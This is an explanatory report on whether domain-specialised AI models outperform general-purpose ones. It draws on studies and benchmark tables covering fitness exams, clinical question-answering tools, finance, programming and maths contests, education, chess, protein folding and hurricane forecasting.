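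FitOne-8B is one of the clearer successes for specialised training at equal model size. In *Enhancing Fitness Intelligence through Domain-Specific LLM Post-Training*, Zhao, Yang and Jiang (2026) made it from the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. They trained it first on 30 billion tokens of fitness and general text, then on worked examples, and finally with reinforcement learning. They tested it on two American certification exams for fitness professionals, ACSM-EP and NSCA-CSCS, and on a set of general tests.

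| Training added to Qwen3-8B | General tests | ACSM-EP | NSCA-CSCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 51.6 | 69.6 |
| Text only | 66.2 | 53.8 | 72.2 |
| Worked examples only | 69.5 | 52.9 | 73.8 |
| Text and worked examples | 70.1 | 55.5 | 76.9 |
| Worked examples and reinforcement learning | 69.8 | 54.1 | 75.3 |
| All three (FitOne-8B) | 70.8 | 56.8 | 78.5 |

The full training raised the exam scores by 5.2 and 8.9 points, which Zhao and colleagues report as gains of 10.09% and 12.73% relative to the original scores. Training on text alone caused some forgetting, but the later stages more than offset it.

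The general scores also rose, which makes the result harder to interpret. Each stage included general data, so some of the gain on the exams may come from better reasoning rather than knowledge of fitness. To settle this, the experiment needed a version of Qwen3-8B with the same amount of additional training on general data alone, but it didn't include one. Using a larger model could also have provided some of the gain. Without any fitness training, Qwen3-14B scored higher than FitOne-8B on ACSM-EP (58.4) but lower on NSCA-CSCS (74.1).

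Training on the whole field worked better than training on a single exam topic. Qwen3-8B scored 72.1 on exercise technique after fine-tuning for that topic, while FitOne-8B, which was trained on the whole field, scored 79.7 without that fine-tuning and 83.5 with it. Some breadth in training seems to help even within a specialised field.

Specialised training had the opposite effect on UltraMedical, the medical model that did worse than the general Llama-3.1-8B on two tests of jargon. In one test, the models had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options. The general model scored 76.1% and UltraMedical 74.1%, a gap that could be due to chance. In the other, they had to decide whether a word in a patient's record was jargon that an ordinary person wouldn't understand. The general model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%, barely better than guessing.

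UltraMedical's main mistake was to label ordinary words as jargon, which it did in 367 of the 368 questions that it got wrong and the general model got right. The researchers traced this to individual parts of the model. Much the same parts mattered in both models, but UltraMedical relied more heavily on those that favoured the answer "jargon". Its score rose to 56.1% when the researchers adjusted how much each part counted, without retraining the model. The adjustment removed the influence of one part entirely, and UltraMedical then stopped labelling "tablet" as jargon. The same procedure made the general model slightly worse.

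*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* doesn't establish that medical content caused the problem, because other features of UltraMedical's training could have caused it. The second test also partly measures how well a model judges what patients understand, which it could get wrong despite knowing a lot of medicine.

LitBench comes closest to isolating the effect of the field the training data comes from. Varvarigos and colleagues trained two copies of the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same tasks and the same amount of data. One copy was trained on papers from a single field and the other on random papers from unrelated fields. The table gives their accuracy at recommending papers to cite, and the model's accuracy before this training.

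| Field of the test | Before training | Trained on random papers | Trained on papers in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative biology | 4.4% | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Quantum physics | 1.6% | 44.4% | 52.0% |
| Robotics | 2.0% | 51.1% | 55.7% |

Practising the task on papers from any field added 43 to 49 points, and using papers from the right field added another 5 to 9. Most of the apparent expertise in a field was therefore familiarity with the task. The choice of papers made very little difference to performance on the writing tasks.

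Training on a narrower field improved results further. On papers about uses of AI in biology, a model trained on 10,000 papers from that niche recommended citations with 39.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% after training on biology papers and 34.3% after training on AI papers. A model with so few parameters and so little training has a lot to gain from a narrow choice of data, but these results don't show that the same would be true of a frontier model.

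### What decides whether specialising helps?

Specialised training helps most with things the original model does badly. On the NSCA-CSCS exam, FitOne-8B improved most over its original model, Qwen3-8B, in organisation and administration. This was Qwen3-8B's worst topic, and the score rose from 53.8 to 71.6. In Qwen3-8B's best topic, the score rose only from 90.0 to 90.6.

Further training can make a model worse at a task it already does well. Varvarigos and colleagues also trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on each of their three fields. Its similarity score for writing titles rose from 0.78 to 0.81 in biology, but fell from 0.84 to 0.82 in robotics and from 0.83 to 0.82 in quantum physics. All three scores ended up at about the same level, perhaps because the model learned to imitate the titles in its training examples, whether or not that was an improvement. The same training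 raised its accuracy at recommending citations from under 20% to around 70%.

The training also has to match the task closely. FitOne's training text included guidelines from the American College of Sports Medicine, which runs one of the two exams. UltraMedical also had medical training, but a model can learn a lot of medicine without learning which words confuse patients.

In the fitness experiments, larger models did not consistently gain less from specialised training. When Zhao and colleagues applied their method to standard Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, scores on ACSM-EP rose by 5.1, 5.2, 5.9 and 6.5 points respectively. On NSCA-CSCS, the model with 8 billion parameters gained the most. But these models all belong to the same generation. General models improve with each generation, which should leave less for specialised training to add, and the gains could still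 shrink if developers put more fitness material into the training of a later generation.

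## In which fields have general models overtaken specialised ones?

General-purpose models have beaten well-known specialised ones in finance, programming contests, olympiad mathematics, education and the interpretation of scientific figures. In medicine, the most closely studied field, two studies from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions.

### Clinical tools against frontier models

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI answer doctors' questions using a language model and retrieval from medical literature. In early 2026 investors valued OpenEvidence at $12 billion, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

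Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) first published the best-known challenge to these products as a preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. They reported that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat both products on 1,000 test questions. A reviewer for *Nature Medicine* objected that no physician had judged the answers, so the version the journal published on 12 June 2026 added a test judged by physicians. That version also used newer general models.

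The published study has three parts. The first used 500 MedQA questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The second used 500 health questions from HealthBench, a test developed by OpenAI, and three AI models graded the answers against physician-written criteria. The third used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, had typed into its private version of GPT. Twelve US physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. The table combines scores from TechTarget and the journal's *Peer Review File*.

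| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google's AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

On MedQA, Claude answered only three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence, which could easily be luck. The gaps on HealthBench are much larger, but the three AI models that graded the answers, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were also being tested in the study. Vishwanath and colleagues accept that the physicians' ratings are the main evidence and HealthBench is supplementary.

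All 12 physicians ranked the three frontier models above the two clinical products. The products did about as well as AI Overview, Google's free summary of search results. The physicians found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or invented facts, but UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1–3% for OpenEvidence and the frontier models.

OpenEvidence's lowest rating was for clarity, at 2.84. Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge, but the physicians' written comments only partly support this. By the researchers' classification, comments on OpenEvidence's low-scoring answers included 13 complaints about disorganisation, 15 about incomplete clinical content and 12 about missing safety-critical information. GPT-5.2 and Claude each had four complaints about missing safety-critical information,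 and Gemini had two. Comments were optional, so these counts are only a rough guide.

The physicians often disagreed about individual answers. Their agreement was between 0.10 and 0.20, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were by a single point, and each system's average draws on 300 ratings, so the overall ranking is more reliable than any one rating.

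### Objections to the study

OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the study and apologise. According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the company accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest and serious flaws in their methods.

One criticism is that the frontier models may have seen the test answers during training, because MedQA and HealthBench are public. A reviewer pointed out that public tests partly measure how new a model is, which favours companies that update their models often. Vishwanath and colleagues replied that the systems fell into the same two groups on the 100 hospital questions, which had never been public. This is a good answer to the concern about training data, but the questions came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a GPT system and who may ask a medical reference tool for different things.

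Another objection is that physicians may have rewarded good writing. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved, told Spichak that frontier models have an advantage in such ratings because they are more fluent and conversational. Ghassemi still considered the hospital questions one of the most convincing parts of the study. A reviewer had suggested making the answers similar in length or format, but Vishwanath and colleagues declined because doctors see each product's own format in practice. Keeping those formats is reasonable for helping doctors choose a product, but it makes the ratings less useful for judging which system has more medical knowledge.

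The alleged conflict of interest concerns an earlier request. OpenEvidence says the researchers asked to use its system to power their own hospital's medical AI, which would have been a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, told Spichak that they had disclosed their relevant interests as the journal required and stood by their results. He declined to comment further. A competing interest could have affected the study's design, including the choice of questions, but it is less likely to have affected the ratings, because the physicians didn't know which system they were rating.

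UpToDate complained that outsiders can't repeat the test. The researchers published their scoring criteria and some sample questions, but not the full set of hospital questions.

The systems also ran under different conditions. The researchers typed questions into the clinical products' websites but reached the frontier models through programming interfaces, which gave them more control over settings. On the public tests, they collected some of the clinical products' answers between September and November 2025 and the frontier models' answers in February 2026. Every system answered the hospital questions in February, so the difference in dates affects only the public tests.

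### A study with the opposite result

OpenEvidence won a second study later in June 2026. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence and compared its answers with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search. Without knowing which systems had written the answers, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties.

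Feng and colleagues report the results as a win difference:

win difference = (comparisons won − comparisons lost) / all comparisons

A system that always wins scores 100%, and one that wins and loses equally often scores zero. The table gives the main results, which come from physicians who saw the answers without citations.

| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness | Quality of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
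| OpenEvidence | +24.7% | +29.6% | +38.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1% | +3.5% | −2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5% | −13.7% | −14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1% | −19.4% | −22.1% |

Taken together, all the physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%. In the remaining 40%, they thought the answers were about equally accurate.

OpenEvidence helped to plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the researchers works for the company, and Feng analysed the results without knowing which system was which. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the survey. About half of the respondents already had OpenEvidence accounts and may have preferred its answers because the style was familiar. But physicians without accounts also favoured OpenEvidence on accuracy, by 22.6 points, compared with 33.8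 among account holders.

Answer length explains much of GPT-5.5's poor result. Its answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and its win difference for accuracy was −23.2% when its answer was shorter but +2.1% when it was longer. OpenEvidence still had a win difference of +17.2% when its answer was shorter, so length doesn't explain its lead.

Each study took its real questions from a source that favoured the winner. The hospital's questions came from a GPT system, and the other study's came from OpenEvidence. Feng and colleagues left out follow-up questions, and many of the questions in their published sample are short requests for facts, such as what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research centre and wasn't involved in the *Nature Medicine* study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up drug doses but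 takes difficult cases to a general model.

The source of the questions doesn't fully explain why the two studies disagree, because their results also differed on HealthBench. On a set of 187 HealthBench questions in Feng and colleagues' study, OpenEvidence won with a win difference of 14.1% on accuracy. In the *Nature Medicine* study, it scored about 25 points below GPT-5.2 on HealthBench. The studies used different samples and some different model versions. They also graded answers differently, with physicians comparing answers directly in one study and AI models applying fixed criteria in the other. The grading method may therefore matter as much as the systems.

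A third comparison, from November 2026, gives specialised systems some further support. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general models and two medical systems on 1,536 items in Chinese. The medical systems Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence came first and second overall, scoring 0.563 and 0.449, but the general-purpose Kimi K3 was almost level with OpenEvidence at 0.446.

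The systems' ranking depended on the type of question. All ten answered at least 311 of 319 questions about medical guidelines correctly. When the question described a patient and specified what to find out, Baichuan-M4 scored 0.658 and OpenEvidence came seventh with 0.363. When the systems received a real laboratory report and had to work out the problem themselves, OpenEvidence came first with 0.447, ahead of Baichuan-M4 with 0.374 and Kimi K3 with 0.345. Many of the points on these reports required naming a supporting source, which probably helps OpenEvidence, which is designed to cite medical literature. The researchers warn against generalising about medical systems from only two of them.

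Frontier models have therefore caught up with or passed the clinical products on exam questions. The evidence is mixed for the questions doctors ask at work, and a hospital would learn more by testing both kinds of system on its own clinicians' questions.

### How much does medical training add?

Neither study of OpenEvidence measures the effect of specialised training. The makers of the clinical products don't disclose which base models they use or how they train them. OpenEvidence could owe its success mainly to medical training, to good retrieval, or to instructions that produce answers doctors like. The frontier models could also search the web in both studies, so the studies compared complete systems, each with a model and a way of finding documents.

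*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by using two models of the same size and design. Gemma 27B is Google's general-purpose model, and MedGemma 27B is a version of it with extra medical training. Both had to write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses, which are papers that combine the results of many earlier studies. In one condition the models received only the title and had to rely on what they had learned in training. In others they also received abstracts. Three AI models scored the conclusions from 0 to 5.

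| Information supplied | Gemma 27B | MedGemma 27B | MedGemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 1.77 | 2.17 | 0.40 |
| Title and five abstracts per search | 2.37 | 2.68 | 0.31 |
| Title and ten abstracts per search | 2.31 | 2.46 | 0.15 |
| Title and all the correct abstracts | 2.58 | 2.72 | 0.14 |

Medical training helped most when the models had no sources. With all the correct abstracts, MedGemma's lead over Gemma fell to 0.14 points, small enough to be due to chance. Retrieval made a bigger difference than medical training. The correct abstracts raised Gemma's score by 0.81 points, and Gemma with the abstracts easily beat MedGemma with only the title.

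Ha and colleagues conclude that retrieval largely removes the benefit of medical training. This fits their results when the models were given all the correct abstracts, but real searches also return irrelevant papers. When the models searched 25,000 abstracts and received five per search, MedGemma kept a lead of 0.31 points, about three-quarters of its original advantage. With ten abstracts per search, the lead largely disappeared. Each score also has a margin of error of about 0.2, so it is hard to say how much medical training helps with ordinary retrieval.

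Qwen3 8B, another general model, did as well as MedGemma at less than a third of its size, scoring 2.27 from the title alone and 2.72 with all the correct abstracts. The choice of base model can evidently matter as much as medical training.

Medical training also didn't help MedGemma notice false evidence. Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in the abstracts, and every model they tested wrote a false conclusion from them. MedGemma scored 1.00 and Gemma 0.98, both lower than their scores without abstracts.

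### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

The best-known early case comes from finance. In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters trained from scratch. About half of its training text was financial, including news and company filings. It beat open general models, including the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, on financial tasks.

OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. Later that year Xianzhi Li, Samuel Chan and colleagues compared it with Bloomberg's model in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), using Bloomberg's published scores because the company hadn't released the model. The table gives the scores out of 100, rounded.

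| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether financial news is positive or negative | 51 | 86 |
| Judging opinions in financial posts and headlines | 75 | 88 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82 | 86 |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 61 | 57 |
| Answering a series of questions about company reports | 43 | 76 |

GPT-4's largest leads over BloombergGPT were in judging news and answering questions about company reports, which often required several steps of arithmetic. BloombergGPT stayed slightly ahead at finding names. Overall, training on Bloomberg's financial text didn't make up for BloombergGPT's weaker reasoning and instruction-following. GPT-4 had also received far more training, so the result doesn't show how GPT-4 would have performed with further training on Bloomberg's data.

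### Programming contests

OpenAI's models are an unusually clear example of a specialised model being overtaken by a general one. In 2024 the company trained its general reasoning model o1 further on programming problems to make o1-ioi, which it entered in that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. OpenAI also designed a strategy for the contest by hand. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, and other software grouped them by their behaviour on test inputs and chose which to submit.

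The company's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the models' ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest website. A competitor with a higher rating is expected to beat more opponents.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi | 1,807 |
| o1-ioi with the hand-designed strategy | 2,214 |
| o3 | 2,724 |

In competitive programming, training o1 specifically for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics raised its Codeforces rating by 134 points, and a hand-designed strategy for choosing which solutions to submit added another 407. But o3, the next general model, scored 510 points higher than the specialised model did with that strategy. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, about three months after the olympiad.

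At the contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, close to the middle of the human competitors. On the same problems and with the same limit of 50 submissions each, o3 later scored about 396 without the elaborate strategy, enough for a gold medal. For some problems, o3 had learned to write a slow but simple program first and use it to check the answers of a faster one. OpenAI generated about 1,000 programs per problem with o3, compared with about 10,000 for each part of a problem with o1-ioi.

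This is a good example of Sutton's warning about building human knowledge into a system, because a model learned for itself much of what OpenAI's engineers had designed by hand. But OpenAI's general reasoning models also learn from many programming problems, and o3 had far more reinforcement learning than o1, so this isn't an example of broad training beating training for a specific field.

In August 2025 OpenAI reported that its general reasoning models had earned a gold-medal score at that year's olympiad without being trained specifically for the contest. The score would have placed them sixth among the human competitors.

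### The mathematical olympiad

Google DeepMind's specialised systems were the best AI systems at olympiad mathematics in 2024. AlphaGeometry, published that January, combined a small language model with software that derives geometrical facts by fixed rules. The language model suggested extra points and lines, and the rule-based software tried to complete the proof. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past olympiad geometry problems, while GPT-4 solved none.

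That July, an improved version and a second system, AlphaProof, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

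A year later, in 2025, general models did better under conditions much closer to the students'. An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limits. The olympiad's graders marked Gemini's answers, while OpenAI paid former medallists to mark its model's.

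Gemini was partly specialised, because Google DeepMind had trained this version on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions and general advice about olympiad problems. The problems change every year, so the seven extra points only roughly measure the difference between the systems. AlphaProof kept one practical advantage, because a computer could check its proofs, while people had to check the general models' proofs by reading them.

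### Education

Evidence from education covers much more than contest problems. ELBench, Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, tests practical teaching with tasks such as explaining an idea or guiding a student through a problem. It also tests educational judgement, such as choosing the best response to a struggling student, and whether a model handles unsafe requests properly. The table includes the two education models and four of the seven general ones.

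| Model | Practical teaching | Educational judgement | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.6 | 75.3 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4 | 75.1 | 76.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.7 | 69.5 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84.9 | 71.5 | 89.7 |
| InnoSpark-235B | 87.5 | 65.9 | 78.0 |
| Safe-InnoSpark | 87.3 | 65.2 | 87.6 |

The two InnoSpark models came sixth and seventh of nine in practical teaching, and last in educational judgement. But Safe-InnoSpark, a version with extra safety training, refused 99.7% of the unsafe requests that a model should refuse, the highest rate in the test.

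ELBench's developers are unlikely to have designed the test to disadvantage InnoSpark, which several of them helped to build. But Jiang and colleagues tested all the models only once, so their claim that general models caught up within months rests on comparing newer general models with older education models. InnoSpark's developers described it in July 2025, eight months before OpenAI released GPT-5.4.

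DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a useful comparison because it is not much larger than InnoSpark-235B. InnoSpark was 2.6 points better at practical teaching and 5.6 points worse at educational judgement. The teaching test had only 45 items, so the first difference may be due to chance. The judgement test had 1,000 items, but the models often all chose the same answer, one that the experts had rejected, so its scores may partly reflect a disagreement about what good teaching is.

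The contest results count against Jiang and colleagues' suggestion that the advantage of specialised training lasts longest in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming. Checkable answers make it easier to train specialised models, but they help frontier developers train general models in the same fields just as much.

### Scientific figures

General models are also much better at interpreting laboratory results. *Science Edge Evaluation* has 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science, most of which require reading images such as spectra and microscope pictures. General models averaged 37.3% and science models 25.0%, and the gap between the best model of each kind was even larger.

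Gemini 4 Argon answered 54.9% of the questions correctly, almost 26 points more than the best science model, Intern-S2 Preview-397B. The science model still beat several mid-ranking general models. The test even disadvantages some general models, because it counts refusals as wrong and Claude models refused some questions about viruses and other pathogens.

The result may reflect the models' ability to read images more than their knowledge of science. Imprecise reading of images, such as taking the wrong value from a graph, was the most common cause of errors and accounted for about a third of a typical model's mistakes. Scientific training may do little to fix this. The benchmark's developers tested only four science models because they found few that could handle images.

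They acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of model size or training methods. For example, Kimi K3, one of the general models, has about seven times as many parameters as Intern-S2 Preview-397B.

### Larger, newer and more expensive

General models won these comparisons in fields where frontier developers already had reasons to improve their models. Programming and mathematics are useful for training reasoning and for showing progress to the public. Medicine, finance and education have large markets and plenty of published text. A law firm or investment company with private records is in a different position, because frontier developers don't have those records to train on.

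Most of the winning general models had advantages other than breadth. GPT-4 had much more training than BloombergGPT, o3 was a generation newer than o1-ioi, and Gemini Deep Think came out a year after AlphaProof. The general models that did best on the education test were also newer than InnoSpark. A buyer can use these comparisons to see which model gave the best answers on a certain date, but not to conclude that a general model would still beat a specialised version of itself.

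Two of the cases compare a specialised model with the general model it came from, and the specialised one did better in both. MedGemma beat Gemma on every kind of information in the table above, though not always by a convincing margin, and o1-ioi had a higher rating than o1. But at least in programming, the next generation of general models brought a much larger improvement than specialised training did.

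Larger general models also usually cost more to run, and most of these studies don't compare costs. One possible exception is o3, which needed fewer attempts than o1-ioi in the programming contest, though each attempt may have used more computation. Among clinical tools, the general model can be cheaper for the customer. The *Peer Review File* gives GPT-5.2's price as $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens, while an individual subscription to UpToDate costs about $699 a year. A question with 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output would cost about 3 cents with GPT-5.2, before any charges for searches and hidden reasoning. At that price, a doctor would have to ask about 64 questions a day to spend $699 in a year. OpenEvidence is free to verified US clinicians because advertisers pay for it, so its price is a poor guide to what its answers cost to produce.

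## On which tasks do specialised models still lead?

Specialised systems still clearly beat general-purpose models at chess and at predicting the shapes of proteins. In early 2026, a small specialised model beat much larger general-purpose ones at reading documents. Specialised AI models also now produce some of the best hurricane forecasts, although their rivals there are physics simulations and human forecasters rather than general-purpose models.

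### Chess

Rosenblat uses chess as the main example in an article that the technology publisher O'Reilly republished in August 2026. Stockfish, a free chess program, runs on an ordinary computer and is widely considered much stronger than any human. Language models need far more computing power, yet they became known for making illegal moves. According to Rosenblat, this is because most of their parameters and training serve abilities that are useless in chess.

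A chess engine such as Stockfish has two parts. The evaluation scores a position by how far one side is ahead, usually in hundredths of a pawn. The search tries out moves and replies, scores the resulting positions, and assumes each player will choose their best move.

Checking every sequence of moves would take too long, so chess engines use alpha-beta pruning to skip those that can't affect the choice. Suppose White is comparing two moves. After the first, Black's best reply leaves White half a pawn ahead. After the second, the engine soon finds a reply that leaves White three pawns behind. It can reject the second move without looking at Black's other replies, because Black would never pick one that was better for White.

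Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, combined search with handwritten evaluation rules and examined about 200 million positions a second. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a small neural network. Since a move changes only a few squares, the network can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero learned to evaluate positions by playing against themselves, and they focus their search on the moves their networks rate as promising.

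*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) measured how well general models play chess without an engine. Each model played 32 games against eight engines of different strengths. The table gives the models' estimated ratings on the scale of Lichess, a chess website, along with typical ratings for titled human players.

| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
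| Median grandmaster | 2,730 |
| QUEEN, a chess model with 4 billion parameters | 2,697 |
| Median international master | 2,560 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,822 |

If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect this average score per game:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

QUEEN is rated 496 points above Gemini, so its expected score against Gemini is about 0.95. Thirty-two games is a small sample, so any of these ratings could easily be wrong by 100 points, but errors of that size wouldn't close the gap. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 or Gemini 4, which are newer and may play better.

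General models have improved a lot at chess. In *LLM Chess* (2025), the best language model, OpenAI's o3, had a rating of about 758. The best models now rate over 1,400 points higher on another test, and the tests' different scales are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Rosenblat's description of chatbots that break the rules on almost every move no longer fits the best models, which play like strong club players but are still far behind chess engines.

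QUEEN gets its strength from Leela's chess network, which has 240 million parameters and is connected to SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion. Extra layers give the language model access to the chess network's representation of each of the 64 squares. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the chess network with a written list of the pieces, the rating of an early version of QUEEN fell from 1,782 to 514, the same as that of a model that had lost all 32 of its games.

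Seven rounds of training then raised QUEEN's rating from 1,782 to 2,697. In each round, QUEEN suggested three moves and analysed the position after each one. Another language model merged these analyses into one explanation, and QUEEN learned to produce that explanation directly, without running a search during play.

QUEEN's lead depends on what the test measures. On 1,000 chess puzzles, its first move avoided a serious mistake 91.6% of the time, compared with 82.5% for Gemini. But a puzzle usually requires a sequence of good moves, and QUEEN's predicted sequence was free of mistakes in 68.8% of cases, hardly more than Gemini's 66.9%. QUEEN was worse at explaining chess ideas, scoring 2.76 out of 5 compared with 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge, which may have raised its own score, but Gemini also scored higher than QUEEN, with 3.30.

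### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its function depends largely on how the chain folds. AlphaFold predicts the 3D position of each atom from the order of the amino acids, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2021, starts by searching databases for similar proteins in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to compensate for a change in the other. The model keeps a grid with an entry for every pair of amino acids, so a chain of 300 needs 90,000 entries. It updates each entry using the others. For example, if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. A final stage turns the grid into coordinates.

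CASP is a contest in which researchers predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2's typical error in the position of the protein chain was just under 1 ångström, which is less than the width of an atom. The next best method had a typical error of 2.8 ångströms.

A text model could in principle write out the same answer, but text is a poor format for it. A protein of 300 amino acids has roughly 2,400 non-hydrogen atoms, so the answer would need about 7,200 coordinates, and a small error early in the chain could misplace everything after it. The same structure also has infinitely many correct sets of coordinates, because it can face in any direction. AlphaFold 2 avoids this problem because its design treats rotated copies as the same structure.

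A general model can learn from text on the web what haemoglobin does and what shape it has, but that wouldn't help it much to predict the shape of a newly discovered protein, which isn't written down anywhere. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades.

The obstacle is the training data rather than the kind of neural network. In 2022 Meta trained ESM-2 much like a language model, but on protein sequences instead of sentences, so it was as specialised as AlphaFold and couldn't write ordinary prose. A structure predictor built on it ran much faster than AlphaFold 2 because it skipped the database search, but it was less accurate on average.

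AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, has less built-in structure than its predecessor. Its developers removed the machinery for rotations and trained the model on randomly rotated examples instead. This change fits Sutton's bitter lesson. The model is also broader, handling DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs as well as proteins, but it is still specialised in molecules, and neither it nor a chatbot can replace the other.

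### Hurricanes

Traditional weather models run on supercomputers and solve equations for the movement of air and heat. A hurricane's path depends on winds across much of the globe, while its strength depends on small-scale processes near its centre. Forecasters have therefore used coarse global models to predict the path and detailed local models to predict the strength.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), an article that accompanied a paper in *Nature* that August, describes a model that predicts both. The model starts with the current state of the global atmosphere, predicts the state a short time later, and repeats the process up to 15 days ahead. It was trained on nearly 20 terabytes of weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. A 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one TPU, so Google can run 1,000 forecasts for each storm and estimate each place's chance of hurricane-force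 winds. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were as accurate as other models' two-day ones.

Researchers outside Google also found that its method had a large advantage in predicting storm paths. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared the method behind Google's model with Europe's main physics-based system. Google's method predicted location better for 90% of the 2025 storms they evaluated, but they found weaknesses in its forecasts of strength.

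AI models used to be much worse at predicting the strength of tropical cyclones. *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (2024) found that four earlier AI models predicted the paths of storms in 2023 about as well as the best models in use, but the AI models made larger errors in predicting strength than a simple formula based on past storms and the storm's current behaviour.

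The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) compares its forecasts with such a formula to measure their skill:

skill = 100 × (formula's error − forecast's error) / formula's error

In 2025 its two-day forecasts for the Atlantic missed a storm's position by 53 nautical miles on average. That error was 72% smaller than the simple formula's, which must therefore have been about 190 nautical miles.

The next table compares Google's model with these official forecasts. The 2025 results are from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), and the 2026 results are from Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

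| Season | Path | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Atlantic | Google slightly better up to three days ahead | Roughly level, with NHC better at 12 and 96 hours |
| 2025, eastern Pacific | Google better from two to five days ahead | NHC among the best throughout; Google behind local hurricane models beyond two days |
| 2026 to 6 September, Atlantic and Pacific | Google better, by up to 30% at five days | Roughly level |

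Cangialosi, Martinez and James Franklin, who compiled the 2026 figures, also co-authored Google's *Nature* paper. The figures still leave little room for bias, because the errors are distances between forecast and actual positions.

These results contradict Wallace Hogsett, the NHC's science officer, who said in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the official forecast was more skilful and consistent than any single model. The NHC's own figures for 2025 support his claim about consistency but not his claim about skill, at least for storm paths.

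Consistency matters because people plan evacuations around forecasts. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, Google's model had the smallest average error in predicting the storm's path. But the model's forecasts shifted back and forth at first, while the official ones moved steadily in the right direction. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the correct path sooner.

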